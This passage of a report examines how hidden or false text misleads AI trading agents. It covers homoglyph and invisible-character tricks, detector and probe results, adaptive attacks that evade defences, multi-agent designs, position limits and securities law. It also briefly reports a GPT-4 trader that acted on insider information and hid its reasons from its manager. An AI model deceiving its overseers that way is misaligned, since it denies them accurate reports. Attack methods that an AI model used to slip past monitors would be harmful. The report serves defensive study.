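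The combined detector was much weaker on some hiding methods it had not been trained on. When acrostics spelled out the prompt, it ranked the altered file above the clean version only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance (50 percent). A simple word-based model scored perfectly on the main test, but only because it had learned markers that the researchers' software left in the altered files.

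Someone may also alter a headline after its publisher releases it. In the fictional Nvidia trade that Ren and colleagues describe, a reviewer can expose the altered headline because the original feed doesn't contain it, but only with a record of exactly what the agent read. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors store both the raw code and the displayed version of every headline. Neither record would expose a lie that the publisher itself released.

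### Restoring altered characters

Software can convert look-alike letters back before a model reads them, but Unicode's standard conversion, NFKC, isn't enough. It simplifies variants such as full-width letters but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it belongs to another alphabet. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested NFKC and a lookup table that replaces common look-alikes with Latin letters on a detector of AI-written text. Look-alike letters fooled the detector in 41 percent of cases, with or without NFKC. The lookup table cut this to 2 percent.

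A longer table of look-alike characters can do more harm than good. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Unicode's full list of confusable characters removed 98 percent of the substituted letters, compared with 62 percent for a shorter, hand-picked table. But the full list caused four of nine AI-text detectors to wrongly flag more human writing as AI-generated, while the short table had no such effect. Rizvani and colleagues point out a similar problem with headlines. An attacker can write "Goog|e" with a vertical bar, but a filter that turned every bar into an "l" would garble genuine headlines that use the bar as a divider.

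Invisible characters are easier to remove. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaning restored 97 percent of the affected documents exactly. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes every character in Unicode's "format" category, which includes most invisible ones. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends removing only the patterns that can encode hidden messages, since a broader filter would also affect emoji.

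Cleaning a text without recording the changes destroys evidence of manipulation. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and logging every change. A Cyrillic letter in the middle of "Nvidia" has few innocent explanations, so a headline containing one deserves a closer look even after the software has repaired it.

### Tone that the results don't explain

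Managed tone leaves no trace in the file, so a detector has to judge whether a report is more positive than the company's results justify. Accounting researchers estimate this by predicting each company's tone from its results:

T = a + b₁E + b₂R + b₃S + u

Here T is the report's sentiment score, E is the change in earnings, R is the share's return over the year and S is the company's size. A regression on many companies gives the values of a and the b's that fit best. The remainder, u, is the abnormal tone.

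Suppose the equation predicts a score of −0.015 for the pump maker whose profit fell by a third, but its MD&A scores −0.005. Its abnormal tone is then +0.010, which in a 10,000-word section could mean 100 fewer negative words than expected.

In the earlier example of companies A and B, subtracting the average tone left the two in the wrong order. Abnormal tone could correct this if the financial results revealed the companies' true qualities of 1.0 and 1.2, because the remainders would then show that A had added more tone than B. But an investor who could read true quality from the results wouldn't need a sentiment score, and the method is less reliable when investors have to depend more on the text.

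A report can be more positive than the company's results explain and still be honest, because results may reveal only part of a company's quality. The managers may know about a large order that hasn't reached the accounts yet, or the report's author may write cheerfully every year. Comparing the report with the company's earlier ones helps identify a habitually cheerful author. Later results help show whether managers were just sharing good news early, since disappointing earnings after unusually positive reports suggest that they were not. But investors have already traded on the report by the time those results appear.

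The regression also treats common behaviour as normal. If most companies with poor results soften their reports, the regression will predict a softened report for every such company, and little of the softening will count as abnormal tone. Researchers can estimate the regression on older filings instead, but then they may mistake ordinary changes in business language for manipulation.

### Bar-Hava's two scores

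Keren Bar-Hava earlier compared the tone of MD&A sections with companies' results, and has since proposed asking LLMs to judge the text directly. *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, her post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes two scores, each from 0 to 5. The AI Orientation Score measures how far a text seems written for software, based on keywords, structured formatting, an impersonal style and consistent tone. The AI Manipulation Exposure Index (AI-MEX) is based on upbeat language despite poor results, missing performance measures, vague ambitions and repeated positive words.

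ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 management discussion and analysis (MD&A) sections from 20 large US companies, covering 2021 to 2024. Orientation scores rose steadily, and AI-MEX scores were significantly higher at companies with weak finances. By 2024, more than 60 percent of the companies had high scores on both.

Sixty percent of 20 companies is 12, so a few companies could change the result. The link between AI-MEX and weak finances is also partly built in, because one of the warning signs is "upbeat language despite poor financials", which a company with good results can't show.

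Bar-Hava treats the close agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini as evidence that the scores are robust. But two models can share a bias, and both received the same scoring rules. She also treats disagreement as useful, because it flags ambiguous language for human review. That may be sensible in practice, but then neither agreement nor disagreement could count against the method. A better test would mix ordinary filings with ones in which investigators had already established that managers manipulated the tone.

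Clear writing also scores as machine-oriented on the Orientation Score. A company that followed DFIN's advice to use clear headings and one name for each measure would probably raise its score while making the report easier for everyone to read. The rise since 2021 may therefore reflect better formatting. AI-MEX comes closer to measuring deception and could help a reviewer choose which reports to read first, but the evidence doesn't support using either score to accuse a company.

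### The limit on text-only filters

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can detect false claims by checking each item's text alone. An invented report of a chief executive's arrest can have the same length, vocabulary, named source and urgent wording as a true one. The two then differ only in whether the arrest happened, which can't be determined from the text.

A filter that can't distinguish invented arrest reports from real ones written in the same form will flag both at the same rate. If it stops 80 percent of the invented reports, it will also stop about 80 percent of the real ones. Making the filter stricter raises both figures.

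The argument applies to filters that judge a single item by its text before anyone has verified it. It does not apply to systems that check the claim against market data, look for it in independent sources or require proof of who published it. It also does not apply to clumsy fakes, whose wording gives them away. Wang and Saxena present it as an empirical claim about how much true and false reports overlap, not as a mathematical proof. Their main evidence is a small experiment on named sources and urgent wording, which also appear in genuine news. But the reasoning holds whenever a liar can copy the form of a real report.

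A filter's average false-positive rate can be low even if it performs badly on one kind of news. For example, a filter that flagged every report of an executive's arrest and nothing else would have a tiny false-positive rate across all news, because such reports are rare, but it would block all the genuine ones. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing defences by how many attacks still succeed at the same false-positive rate on realistic news. To reveal this weakness, the comparison should include enough genuine reports of similarly dramatic events.

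### Rare fakes and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 news items are fake, a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine items will flag 95 fakes and 9,999 genuine items.

| | Fake | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 5 | 989,901 |

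The share of alarms that are correct is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94 percent

or about one in 106. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about one genuine item in 10,500. A fund could save work by checking only alarms about shares it owns, but that wouldn't change the ratio if fakes are equally rare among them. An agent that simply ignored every flagged item would miss almost 10,000 genuine ones to avoid 95 fakes.

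Prompt injections may be rarer still. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for about 4,000 suspicious phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 (43 percent) were real injections, and many of the others came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. That share is far higher than one in 106 because few innocent pages contain such phrases. But the search missed every injection with different wording.

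### Detecting instructions

Detecting instructions to an AI system is easier than checking facts, because the instructions are visible in the extracted text. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on thousands of web pages containing injected instructions, each paired with a copy without them. Most of the injections came from real websites. The table shows results on the pages' HTML. The middle column is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and false-positive rates.

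| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a very small model, to score each attacked page higher than its clean copy. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage, and its false-positive rate rose to 7.4 percent on a simplified text version of the pages. The collection may also make every detector look more accurate than it is, because three AI models decided by majority vote which pages contained injections, and attacks that most of them missed were left out of the test.

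It makes sense to run the detector as a separate step. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing a task, the same model had flagged the page containing it when asked only to look for attacks.

These results come from fixed texts, but a real attacker can keep trying new ones. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and picks one of several options. Before testing new attacks, they built a filter from known ones. It cut the success of the known attacks by 72 percent, but that of new attack sentences by only 27 percent. With the filter in place, the average new text succeeded 18 percent of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 texts on each item and keep the best one succeeded 84 percent of the time.

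Another check deletes the names of the options from the text and measures how much the model's answer changes. In tests, it was good at finding new attack sentences but no better than guessing at finding altered characters. When set to raise false alarms on 5 percent of familiar material, it raised them on 8 to 18 percent of material with new categories or languages. A firm that tunes a detector on last year's news could likewise get more false alarms than expected on this year's.

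Other detectors have also failed against persistent attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight published defences tested, succeeding more than half the time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports attacks that got past every detector it tested, even when detectors were combined, but still describes detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks. Many real attacks are unsophisticated. In Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web, 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections.

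### Reading a model's internal activity

An operator who runs an open model can use a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether the input contains an injection from the numbers the model computes while processing it. Probes can work before the model writes anything, but customers who use a commercial model through its ordinary interface can't see the numbers a probe needs.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five methods on two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. One method, PIShield, applies a classifier to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Another, Attention Tracker, measures whether the model's attention shifts from the operator's instruction to the document. The table shows the chance that each method gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

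| Method | Model | Attacks the model obeyed | Attacks the model ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | Qwen | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield | Gemma | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield was therefore better at detecting attacks that did no harm. Across all attacks, no method performed best on both models. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some attacks by watching how the models responded, but their attackers never saw the detectors' scores, so the results don't show how well the methods would detect attacks designed to evade them.

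Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use attention to predict whether the model will obey an injection. For each attention head, a component that determines which earlier words the model draws on, they calculate

ρ = I / (I + D)

where I is the attention on the operator's instructions and D is the attention on the document. One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present, and a second estimates whether it will succeed. The system blocks the input only if both say yes, so it doesn't reject a useful document over an instruction the model would have ignored. An investor would still want to know that a company's filing contained a hidden instruction, so a financial version should report the attempt even when it lets the document through.

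Qin and colleagues also tested the probes against attackers who could see the probes' scores, and they report that the defence remained strong. Such tests by a defence's own developers have proved too optimistic before. The developers of Data Sentinel, another detector, reported that it missed almost no adaptive attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* describes a short prefix that evaded the detector and turned a sentiment-analysis request into a spam-detection task.

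None of these probes checks whether a text is true. A trading agent that sells after reading a false report of an arrest is still following its operator's instructions, so there may be no diverted attention for the probes to detect.

### When writers know the test

Bar-Hava designed her scores so that anyone, including the companies being scored, could apply them with public AI models. In *Writing MD&A for Robots*, Ervine (July 2025) told corporate lawyers that companies may want to consider how their filings score on both measures. She suggested that outside lawyers could help clients avoid high AI-MEX scores.

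Some of the resulting edits would help investors, such as adding performance measures that the company had left out. But a company could also lower its AI-MEX score by replacing repeated positive words with synonyms, which would not make the report any more honest. Investors could then infer less about the company from a low score, an example of Goodhart's law.

Publishing a test does less damage when writers can pass it only by giving up the trick. A company that knows investors compare the displayed page with the full extracted text can pass only by making its hidden text visible, which defeats the purpose of hiding it. Publishing Murray's list of ten phrases does more damage, because a writer who reads it knows which wording to avoid.

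Keeping a detector secret makes it harder to evade, but also prevents outsiders from checking how often it is wrong. Secrecy fails if attackers can test their texts on the system. Khan and Akhil P's attacker needed only the model's answers to 34 attempts, not access to the filter's code.

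## Making text-reading agents harder to mislead

Detectors miss some misleading text, so the owner of a trading agent also has to limit the damage such text can do once the agent reads it. Defences can act on the model, the software around it, the sources it reads or the trades it proposes. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and few of the tests used false news.

| Where it acts | Measure | Evidence so far |
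|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it to ignore instructions in documents | Large tests, but only with planted instructions |
| System | Let a separate program authorise each order | One test with 44 cases |
| Source | Act only on signed or officially filed statements | Only proposed |
| Source | Wait until independent sources agree | Only proposed |
| Source | Compare the text with past prices | One study, on Bitcoin |
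| Decision | Have separate analysts report to an aggregator | Tested with false news on eight stocks |
| Decision | Shrink orders that rest on weak evidence | Only proposed |
| Decision | Ask a person first | Tested on office tasks, not on false news |

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can train an LLM to follow its operator's instructions and ignore any it finds in documents. Google DeepMind (2025) calls this training "model hardening". An automated attacker plants instructions designed to extract a user's private information, and the developers train the model on examples in which it ignores the planted instructions and completes the user's original request. Google DeepMind reports that this made attacks on Gemini less successful without much effect on its performance on ordinary tasks.

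Early efforts to harden models against prompt injection were only partly successful. One attack program writes many injections, discards the failures and builds on the promising ones. In a test with emails, it succeeded 99.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 percent of the time against the hardened Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek.

Newer models are much harder to mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, also tried 1,810 attacks from its public contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was tested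 with safeguards on, so training may not explain the whole improvement. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result until then on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

The number of attempts and the setting matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to mislead the model failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Every attempt must therefore have failed in some scenarios, while other scenarios were easy to attack.

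This training does little against false claims. The model learns not to follow instructions in a news story, but it still has to accept facts from news stories to be useful for reading them. A false report of an arrest contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Wang and Saxena make the same point about StruQ and Jatmo, two published defences that also train models to resist instructions in data.

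Developers could also train models to discount dramatic news, but a model that discounted every such report would fail to act on the true ones.

### Separating reading from trading

A firm can instead assume that some text will mislead the model and restrict what the model can do. Ren and colleagues describe a design called Authority-Inference Separation, in which the agent can only fill in a form proposing a specific trade. An ordinary program with fixed rules then checks who is asking, whether the agent's owner allows it to make that trade, and whether the right people have approved it. If the proposal passes these checks, the program issues a single-use token for that exact trade.

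In tests, an agent that could act directly accepted all 36 attempts to make it do something unauthorised. An agent with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separated design accepted none and allowed all eight valid requests. An attacker's text can outweigh a rule in the prompt because the model weighs both, but it can't change the program's rules.

Eight valid orders are too few to measure how much the design reduces usefulness. Even if they were a random sample of ordinary orders, a design that wrongly rejected 31 percent of valid orders would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all eight. The developers present the results only as evidence that the mechanism works.

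The checks can also miss trades prompted by false news. An agent that sells Apple shares after a fake report of an arrest is acting within its mandate, so its order still gets a token.

A stricter design also limits what the model can pass on. In the trading program that Rizvani and colleagues attacked, for example, the language model passed only a company name and a sentiment score to the formula that chose the trades. A hidden command to send money abroad would have had no effect, because a score can't contain such a command. But hidden words about losses and job cuts changed the score, which changed some of the trades.

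This design also gives up much of what makes an LLM useful. A formula that receives only a score can't take into account that a merger still needs a regulator's approval, or that a company has lost a customer it was about to drop anyway.

Commercial products combine several partial measures. For Gemini, Google uses classifiers to look for planted instructions, removes suspicious web links and asks users to confirm some actions. Like the training, these measures mainly address planted instructions.

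### What a signature proves

Provenance is verifiable information about who published a text and through which channel. EDGAR already provides a simple form of it by giving each filing an identification number. An agent that reads about a resignation on social media can look for the company's filing and ignore the post if there is none.

A digital signature can provide similar evidence for text that arrives through other channels. The publisher uses a private key, a secret number, to compute a code from the text. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one letter has changed since publication.

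A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved this exact text, but not that the text is true. Liars can sign their posts, so Wang and Saxena would not accept a post just because its author signed it. They propose that agents act only on claims signed by the issuer, the company whose shares are at stake.

The old hoaxes show what this rule would and wouldn't stop. Mark Jakob didn't have Emulex's key, so he couldn't have signed the fake press release as the company. But Internet Wire distributed the release, so an agent that trusted the wire's signature would have accepted it. The 2002 article about United's bankruptcy was genuine, and its signature would still have been valid in 2008, so only a signed date would have shown that it was old. Hackers who take over an organisation's publishing system can also get valid signatures if the system signs everything posted through it.

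A signature also offers no protection when the company itself misleads its readers. The signature on a filing is still valid if the company softened the wording or mentioned the loss of a customer only where readers are likely to miss it.

The main drawback of the rule is that true news often appears first in unsigned reports. A newspaper may report an arrest hours before the company does, and a company has little reason to hurry when the news is bad. An agent that waits for the signed statement would keep its shares while other traders sell. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that adjusts a pension portfolio once a month, but it would defeat most of the purpose of an agent built to trade on breaking news.

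This rule needs infrastructure for company-signed news, which Wang and Saxena say nobody has built yet. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, they found none that both verifies where a story came from and checks the story against other outlets.

Ordinary software should verify the source and enforce the rule. Telling the model who published a story and leaving the rest to its judgement would not be enough. Wang and Saxena note that the fake articles in Lu and Zhang's experiments influenced forecasts equally whichever publisher they named.

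### Counting independent sources

An agent that can't wait for a signed statement can look for other sources that report the same event. How much each one adds depends on whether it learned of the event independently. The odds that a story is true (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) change as follows:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × …

Each L measures how many times more likely a report is to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that police arrested a particular chief executive last night, and each report is 50 times more likely to appear if they did.

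| Reports | Chance of an arrest if the reports are independent | Chance if the others copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 71% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 99% | 4.8% |

Copies of a report add no evidence that it is true, because they would appear whether or not it was. In April 2025, for example, the CNBC and Reuters reports of a tariff pause together provided no more evidence than the claim on X that they repeated.

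Wang and Saxena propose that agents require agreement between independent sources rather than a certain number of reports, because one person can run several accounts or write a single post that credits the same conclusion to several sources. Posts that credited a conclusion to several sources changed 62 percent of decisions in their main experiment.

To count sources properly, an agent would have to trace each report to its origin. It could count reports that cite each other or share unusual wording as one source, but it would still count two newspapers separately if the same anonymous caller had deceived both. Nobody has tested this defence on trading agents. Wang and Saxena haven't tested what happens when genuine reports contradict the false one, either.

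Market data is another possible check. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a structured summary of past prices to check news stories against, and they report that this made it more robust to slanted news. This check should work best on claims about recent price movements. Past prices can't show whether an arrest happened overnight, and once other traders believe a hoax, the price may appear to confirm it, as it did with the tariff pause.

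### Teams of agents

Wang and Saxena tested whether a team of agents resists false news better than a single agent. They built three teams, each ending with the same trader:

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- In the aggregator team, three analysts separately study the company's finances, its price indicators and the mood of the news. An aggregator combines their reports for the trader.
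- In the debate team, three analysts form their own views and then exchange them over two rounds. The trader reads the whole debate.

They tried each of five false texts five times on each of eight stocks, for 200 runs per team. An attack succeeded if the final action differed from what the single agent would do after reading only ordinary news. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Inserted text | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
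|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented event | 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Vague sentiment | 38 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Selected indicators | 62 | 47 | 20 | 88 |
| Invented indicators | 88 | 28 | 3 | 78 |
| False agreement between sources | 88 | 53 | 10 | 88 |
| Average | 75 | 28 | 9 | 74 |

The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run of all three teams, so no team filtered it out at the start. In the aggregator team, the aggregator compared the story with the other analysts' separate assessments and with the real indicators. The trader then received a cautious summary and usually didn't act on the story.

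In the debate, the analysts read one another's comments and came to repeat the same story. The trader then saw three analysts in agreement, and the team counted them as independent sources even though all three were relying on the same false text.

A team that rarely trades could look resistant without filtering anything, so Wang and Saxena also compared each team's decisions with its own normal decisions. With this comparison, the aggregator team's rate barely changed, from 9.0 to 9.5 percent, and the chain's rose from 28.5 to 31.0 percent. The debate team's rose from 74.5 to 83.5 percent, because in some runs the false text moved the team to the action the single agent would have taken anyway.

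This check rules out only a large difference in how often the teams trade. On ordinary news, the aggregator team and the single agent each traded one of the eight stocks. A team that never traded would score a perfect zero against its own normal decisions, so a low score alone doesn't show that a team is reading the news well.

The aggregator team was not tested on true breaking news. In the first minutes after a real arrest, the analysts who study the company's finances and its price indicators would have no more evidence of it than of a fake one, so the aggregator would probably make the trader cautious about both. If so, the team resists fake news partly by reacting less to all sudden news, which may suit a long-term investor but not someone who trades on headlines.

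An aggregator doesn't guarantee protection either. Na and colleagues tested four ways of organising a team and concluded that none was inherently robust. In their tests, an insider who controlled the risk manager, the last agent to decide, almost always got the trade they wanted. Teams are also slow because every step requires another model call. Wang and Saxena say that such systems can take minutes per decision, by which time the price may already reflect the news.

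### Smaller orders on weaker evidence

An agent doesn't have to decide whether a story is simply true or false. It can place a smaller order when the evidence is weaker. Wang and Saxena propose demanding stronger evidence for larger changes to a portfolio, so that no single unverified item can change it by more than a set fraction. A simple version is

largest order = t × f × B

where B is the money available, f is the largest fraction of it that any one story may move, and t is a trust score from 0 to 1.

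Suppose an agent has $20,000 to spend and f is 0.5. The owner sets t at 0.1 for an anonymous post, 0.6 for a story that two independent outlets have confirmed and 1 for an official filing, so the agent can spend up to $1,000, $6,000 and $10,000 respectively. The agent in Wang and Saxena's backtest had no such limit and ordered about $16,000 of shares after reading false good news. If those shares fell by 20 percent when the hoax collapsed, that agent would lose $3,200, while an agent that had spent its $1,000 limit for an anonymous post would lose $200.

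The limit reduces gains from true stories as much as it reduces losses from false ones. If a true post raises the price by 20 percent and a false one lowers it by 20 percent, and nine posts in ten are true, the unrestricted agent earns $2,560 per post on average and the limited one earns $160. If only three in ten are true, the unrestricted agent loses $1,280 per post on average and the limited one loses $80. So the trust score needs to reflect how often that kind of source has been right, which requires a record of past stories and their outcomes.

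The limit also has to apply to all unverified stories combined. Otherwise an attacker could use sixteen posts to trigger sixteen orders of $1,000 each. If the limit also covers sales, an owner with $10,000 of a company's shares could sell only a tenth of them on the first true report of fraud.

The program that enforces the limit should take its figures from the broker, not the agent. Ren and colleagues describe a *TradeTrap* attack in which tampering with an agent's internal state led to a 61 percent loss while the system's overall risk control failed. A limit calculated from false records of what the agent owns could fail in the same way.

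Wang and Saxena expect firms to adopt limits like these before most other defences, because the limits require only modest changes to existing systems. Their test software includes an example that calculates a trust score and uses it to cap orders, but they haven't reported any results for it.

### Asking a person

Another check is human approval, which Robinhood's own agents ask for by default. OpenAI has tested a policy that specifies when its agents should pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The tests used simulated office software and deliberately ambiguous instructions. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

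The remaining failures show the weakness of letting the model decide when to ask for the customer's approval. A broker can avoid this weakness by having its own software refuse any order the customer hasn't approved.

Asking a person to approve an agent's action protects against false news only if the person notices that the news may be false. A customer who reads "sell, because police have arrested the chief executive" on a phone may well agree. The request would be more useful if it showed the original post, who published it and whether anyone else had confirmed the news.

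Even an inattentive person can help by causing a delay. Prices began to recover about two minutes after the AP tweet, so anyone who took ten minutes to answer would probably have heard that it was false. A fixed waiting period would have the same effect without a person. But the delay also applies to true stories. Wang and Saxena estimate that the advantage of trading on news disappears within seconds to minutes, and an agent whose owner is asleep could miss the whole day.

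### Records of which text led to which trade

Some false stories will get through, and the owner then needs to find out which trades they caused. Ren and colleagues list five things a firm must record to reconstruct a decision:

- what the agent read, with the source and time of arrival
- the reasons the agent gave
- the purpose and authorisation of the order
- the version and settings of the model
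- any approval or intervention by a person

The best of the studies they reviewed record three of the five items on the list. The agent's own reasons are the weakest evidence of the five. In one experiment they describe, researchers had GPT-4 play a trader who needed better results and gave it illegal inside information. In most runs it traded on that information, and it usually didn't tell its manager why.

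Good records let a reviewer trace a loss to its cause and find the other decisions that cause affected. In Ren and colleagues' fictional Nvidia trade, the reviewer can trace the loss on day 9 back through the agent's memory to the altered headline of day 1. Searching forward for every decision that used the belief the agent had saved then turns up the purchases on days 3 and 5, but not an unrelated bond trade on day 4. The firm can delete the false belief before it causes another trade. Comparing the agent's books with the broker's also shows that the agent's books list 3,000 shares when it owns 2,800.

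The firm can check whether the headline caused a purchase by rerunning the decision with and without it. One rerun of each proves little, because even frontier models sometimes decide differently on identical inputs. If the agent bought in nine of ten reruns with the headline and in two of ten without it, the headline would very likely have caused the purchase.

Teams of agents are harder to investigate, since one agent may pass false information to another. On a benchmark of failed team tasks from outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time but found the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor could do the first search if ordinary software keeps the records, the auditor can't change them, and a person signs off on its findings.

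### How to test a defence

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against an attacker who studies it. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that testing with weak attacks reveals little about how vulnerable a system is. In one of Google's tests, an attacking model proposes an injection and uses a score from the target system to improve it. Google also tries each injection on many conversations, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had said. Someone testing a trading agent could similarly try each false story with many combinations of shares owned, recent prices and other news.

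Nobody has tested the aggregator team this way. Wang and Saxena wrote their false texts in advance and didn't revise them after seeing how the team reacted. An attacker who did revise them would probably start with selected indicators, which already succeeded 20 percent of the time. Wang and Saxena did tailor one attack to the debate team, by adding a claim that the analysts had unanimously agreed to sell. That attack had already succeeded 97 percent of the time, so the added claim could raise its success rate only slightly, to 100 percent.

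A defence must also be tested on how much genuine news it blocks. Suppose filter A stops 90 percent of false stories but blocks 20 percent of genuine ones, while filter B stops 60 percent and blocks 2 percent. To tell which is better, a tester has to make A less strict until it also blocks 2 percent of genuine stories, then count how many false stories it still stops. This is why Wang and Saxena say defences should be compared at the same false-positive rate, and preferably at a range of rates.

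The two results offered for comparison, 61.7 percent for the undefended agent and 9.5 percent for the aggregator team, come from different tests. In the team test, the undefended agent scored 75 percent. Both results have false-positive rates of about zero, but those rates come from ordinary news, so they don't show how often a defence would stop an agent from acting on a real arrest or takeover.

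The attack success rate can also understate how well a defence works, because it counts any change in the agent's action. A position limit that shrinks a $16,000 order to $1,000 would appear to achieve nothing. A fair test of position limits must also measure the money at risk.

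## How US securities law applies

Some misleading text will get past every defence. Investors who lose money because of it may sue the writer, and the government may prosecute. Both would rely mainly on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Courts have defined the Act's central terms by asking how a "reasonable investor" would react. The law clearly prohibits inventing an arrest to move a share price, though it is much less clear whether a company breaks the law by publishing text that would mislead software but not a person.

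### Fraud under section 10(b)

Section 10(b) of the act bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks the SEC's rules in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, has three parts. Part (a) covers schemes to defraud. Part (b) covers untrue statements of material facts, and omissions that make other statements misleading. Part (c) covers conduct that operates as a fraud or deceit "upon any person."

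An investor who sues under the rule has to prove six things:

| Element | What it means | Leading Supreme Court case |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A false or misleading statement, or a deceptive scheme | *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) |
| Materiality | A reasonable investor would consider the fact important | *TSC v. Northway* (1976) |
| Scienter | The defendant intended to deceive or, in the lower courts, was reckless | *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) |
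| Connection with trading | The investor bought or sold the security | *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor* (1975) |
| Reliance | The deception influenced the investor's trade | *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) |
| Loss | The deception caused the investor to lose money | *Dura v. Broudo* (2005) |

The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, so it can act against a lie even if nobody lost money. Prosecutors don't have to prove reliance or loss either, but they must show beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully.

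In *TSC*, a case about a document that asked shareholders to approve a sale of their company, the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. *Basic* applied this test to Rule 10b-5. *The "Reasonable Investor" of Federal Securities Law* (Rose, 2017) describes how companies have asked for numerical cut-offs instead. The Court has repeatedly refused such bright-line tests, fearing that they would give fraudsters a roadmap.

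*Basic* also let investors sue over statements they had never read. Suppose a false statement raises a share's price from $50 to $52. A woman who never reads filings buys 100 shares at $52, and the price returns to $50 when the truth comes out. She has lost $200 because she trusted a price that reflected the false statement. If the market for the share is efficient, meaning that the price quickly reflects public information, courts presume that she relied on the statement. Lawyers call this reasoning the fraud-on-the-market theory. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, as the Court confirmed in *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014).

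Under this presumption, the woman in the example can sue even if the only traders who reacted to the statement were computer programs, because their reaction still affected her price.

### Manipulation under section 9

"Manipulative" has a narrower meaning in securities law than in everyday speech. In *Santa Fe v. Green* (1977), a parent company bought out a subsidiary's minority shareholders for $150 a share. The shareholders said their shares were worth at least $772, but the company had told them everything they needed to judge the price. The Court held that unfair treatment without deception or manipulation does not violate section 10(b). It described manipulation as practices such as rigging prices and wash sales, in which the same person is really both buyer and seller.

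Section 9 of the act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, bans specific kinds of manipulation. Most involve trades, but section 9(a)(4) covers statements. It bars anyone who is buying, selling or offering to buy or sell a security from making a false or misleading statement about a material fact to induce others to trade. The speaker must have known, or "had reasonable ground to believe", that the statement was false or misleading.

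Under section 9(f), anyone who bought or sold at a price affected by the violation can sue a person who willfully took part in it. The text doesn't mention reliance, although some lower courts have required it. Investors have to sue within one year of discovering the facts, compared with two years under Rule 10b-5.

However misleading a company's report is, section 9(a)(4) applies only if the company is trading in its own shares. That includes selling new shares, and Cao and colleagues found that companies about to raise large amounts of money were among those that adapted most to machine readers.

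The four cases below use the invented pump maker that has lost its largest customer. The table shows how the elements would probably apply.

| | Milder words | Buried fact | Hidden text | Outsider's false post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Rarely | If other statements become misleading | Yes for a false claim, unsettled for an instruction | Yes |
| Materiality | Usually not | Yes for a major customer | Depends on the text | Usually |
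| Scienter | Hard to prove | Possible, from drafts and tests | Usually easy to prove | Usually easy to prove |
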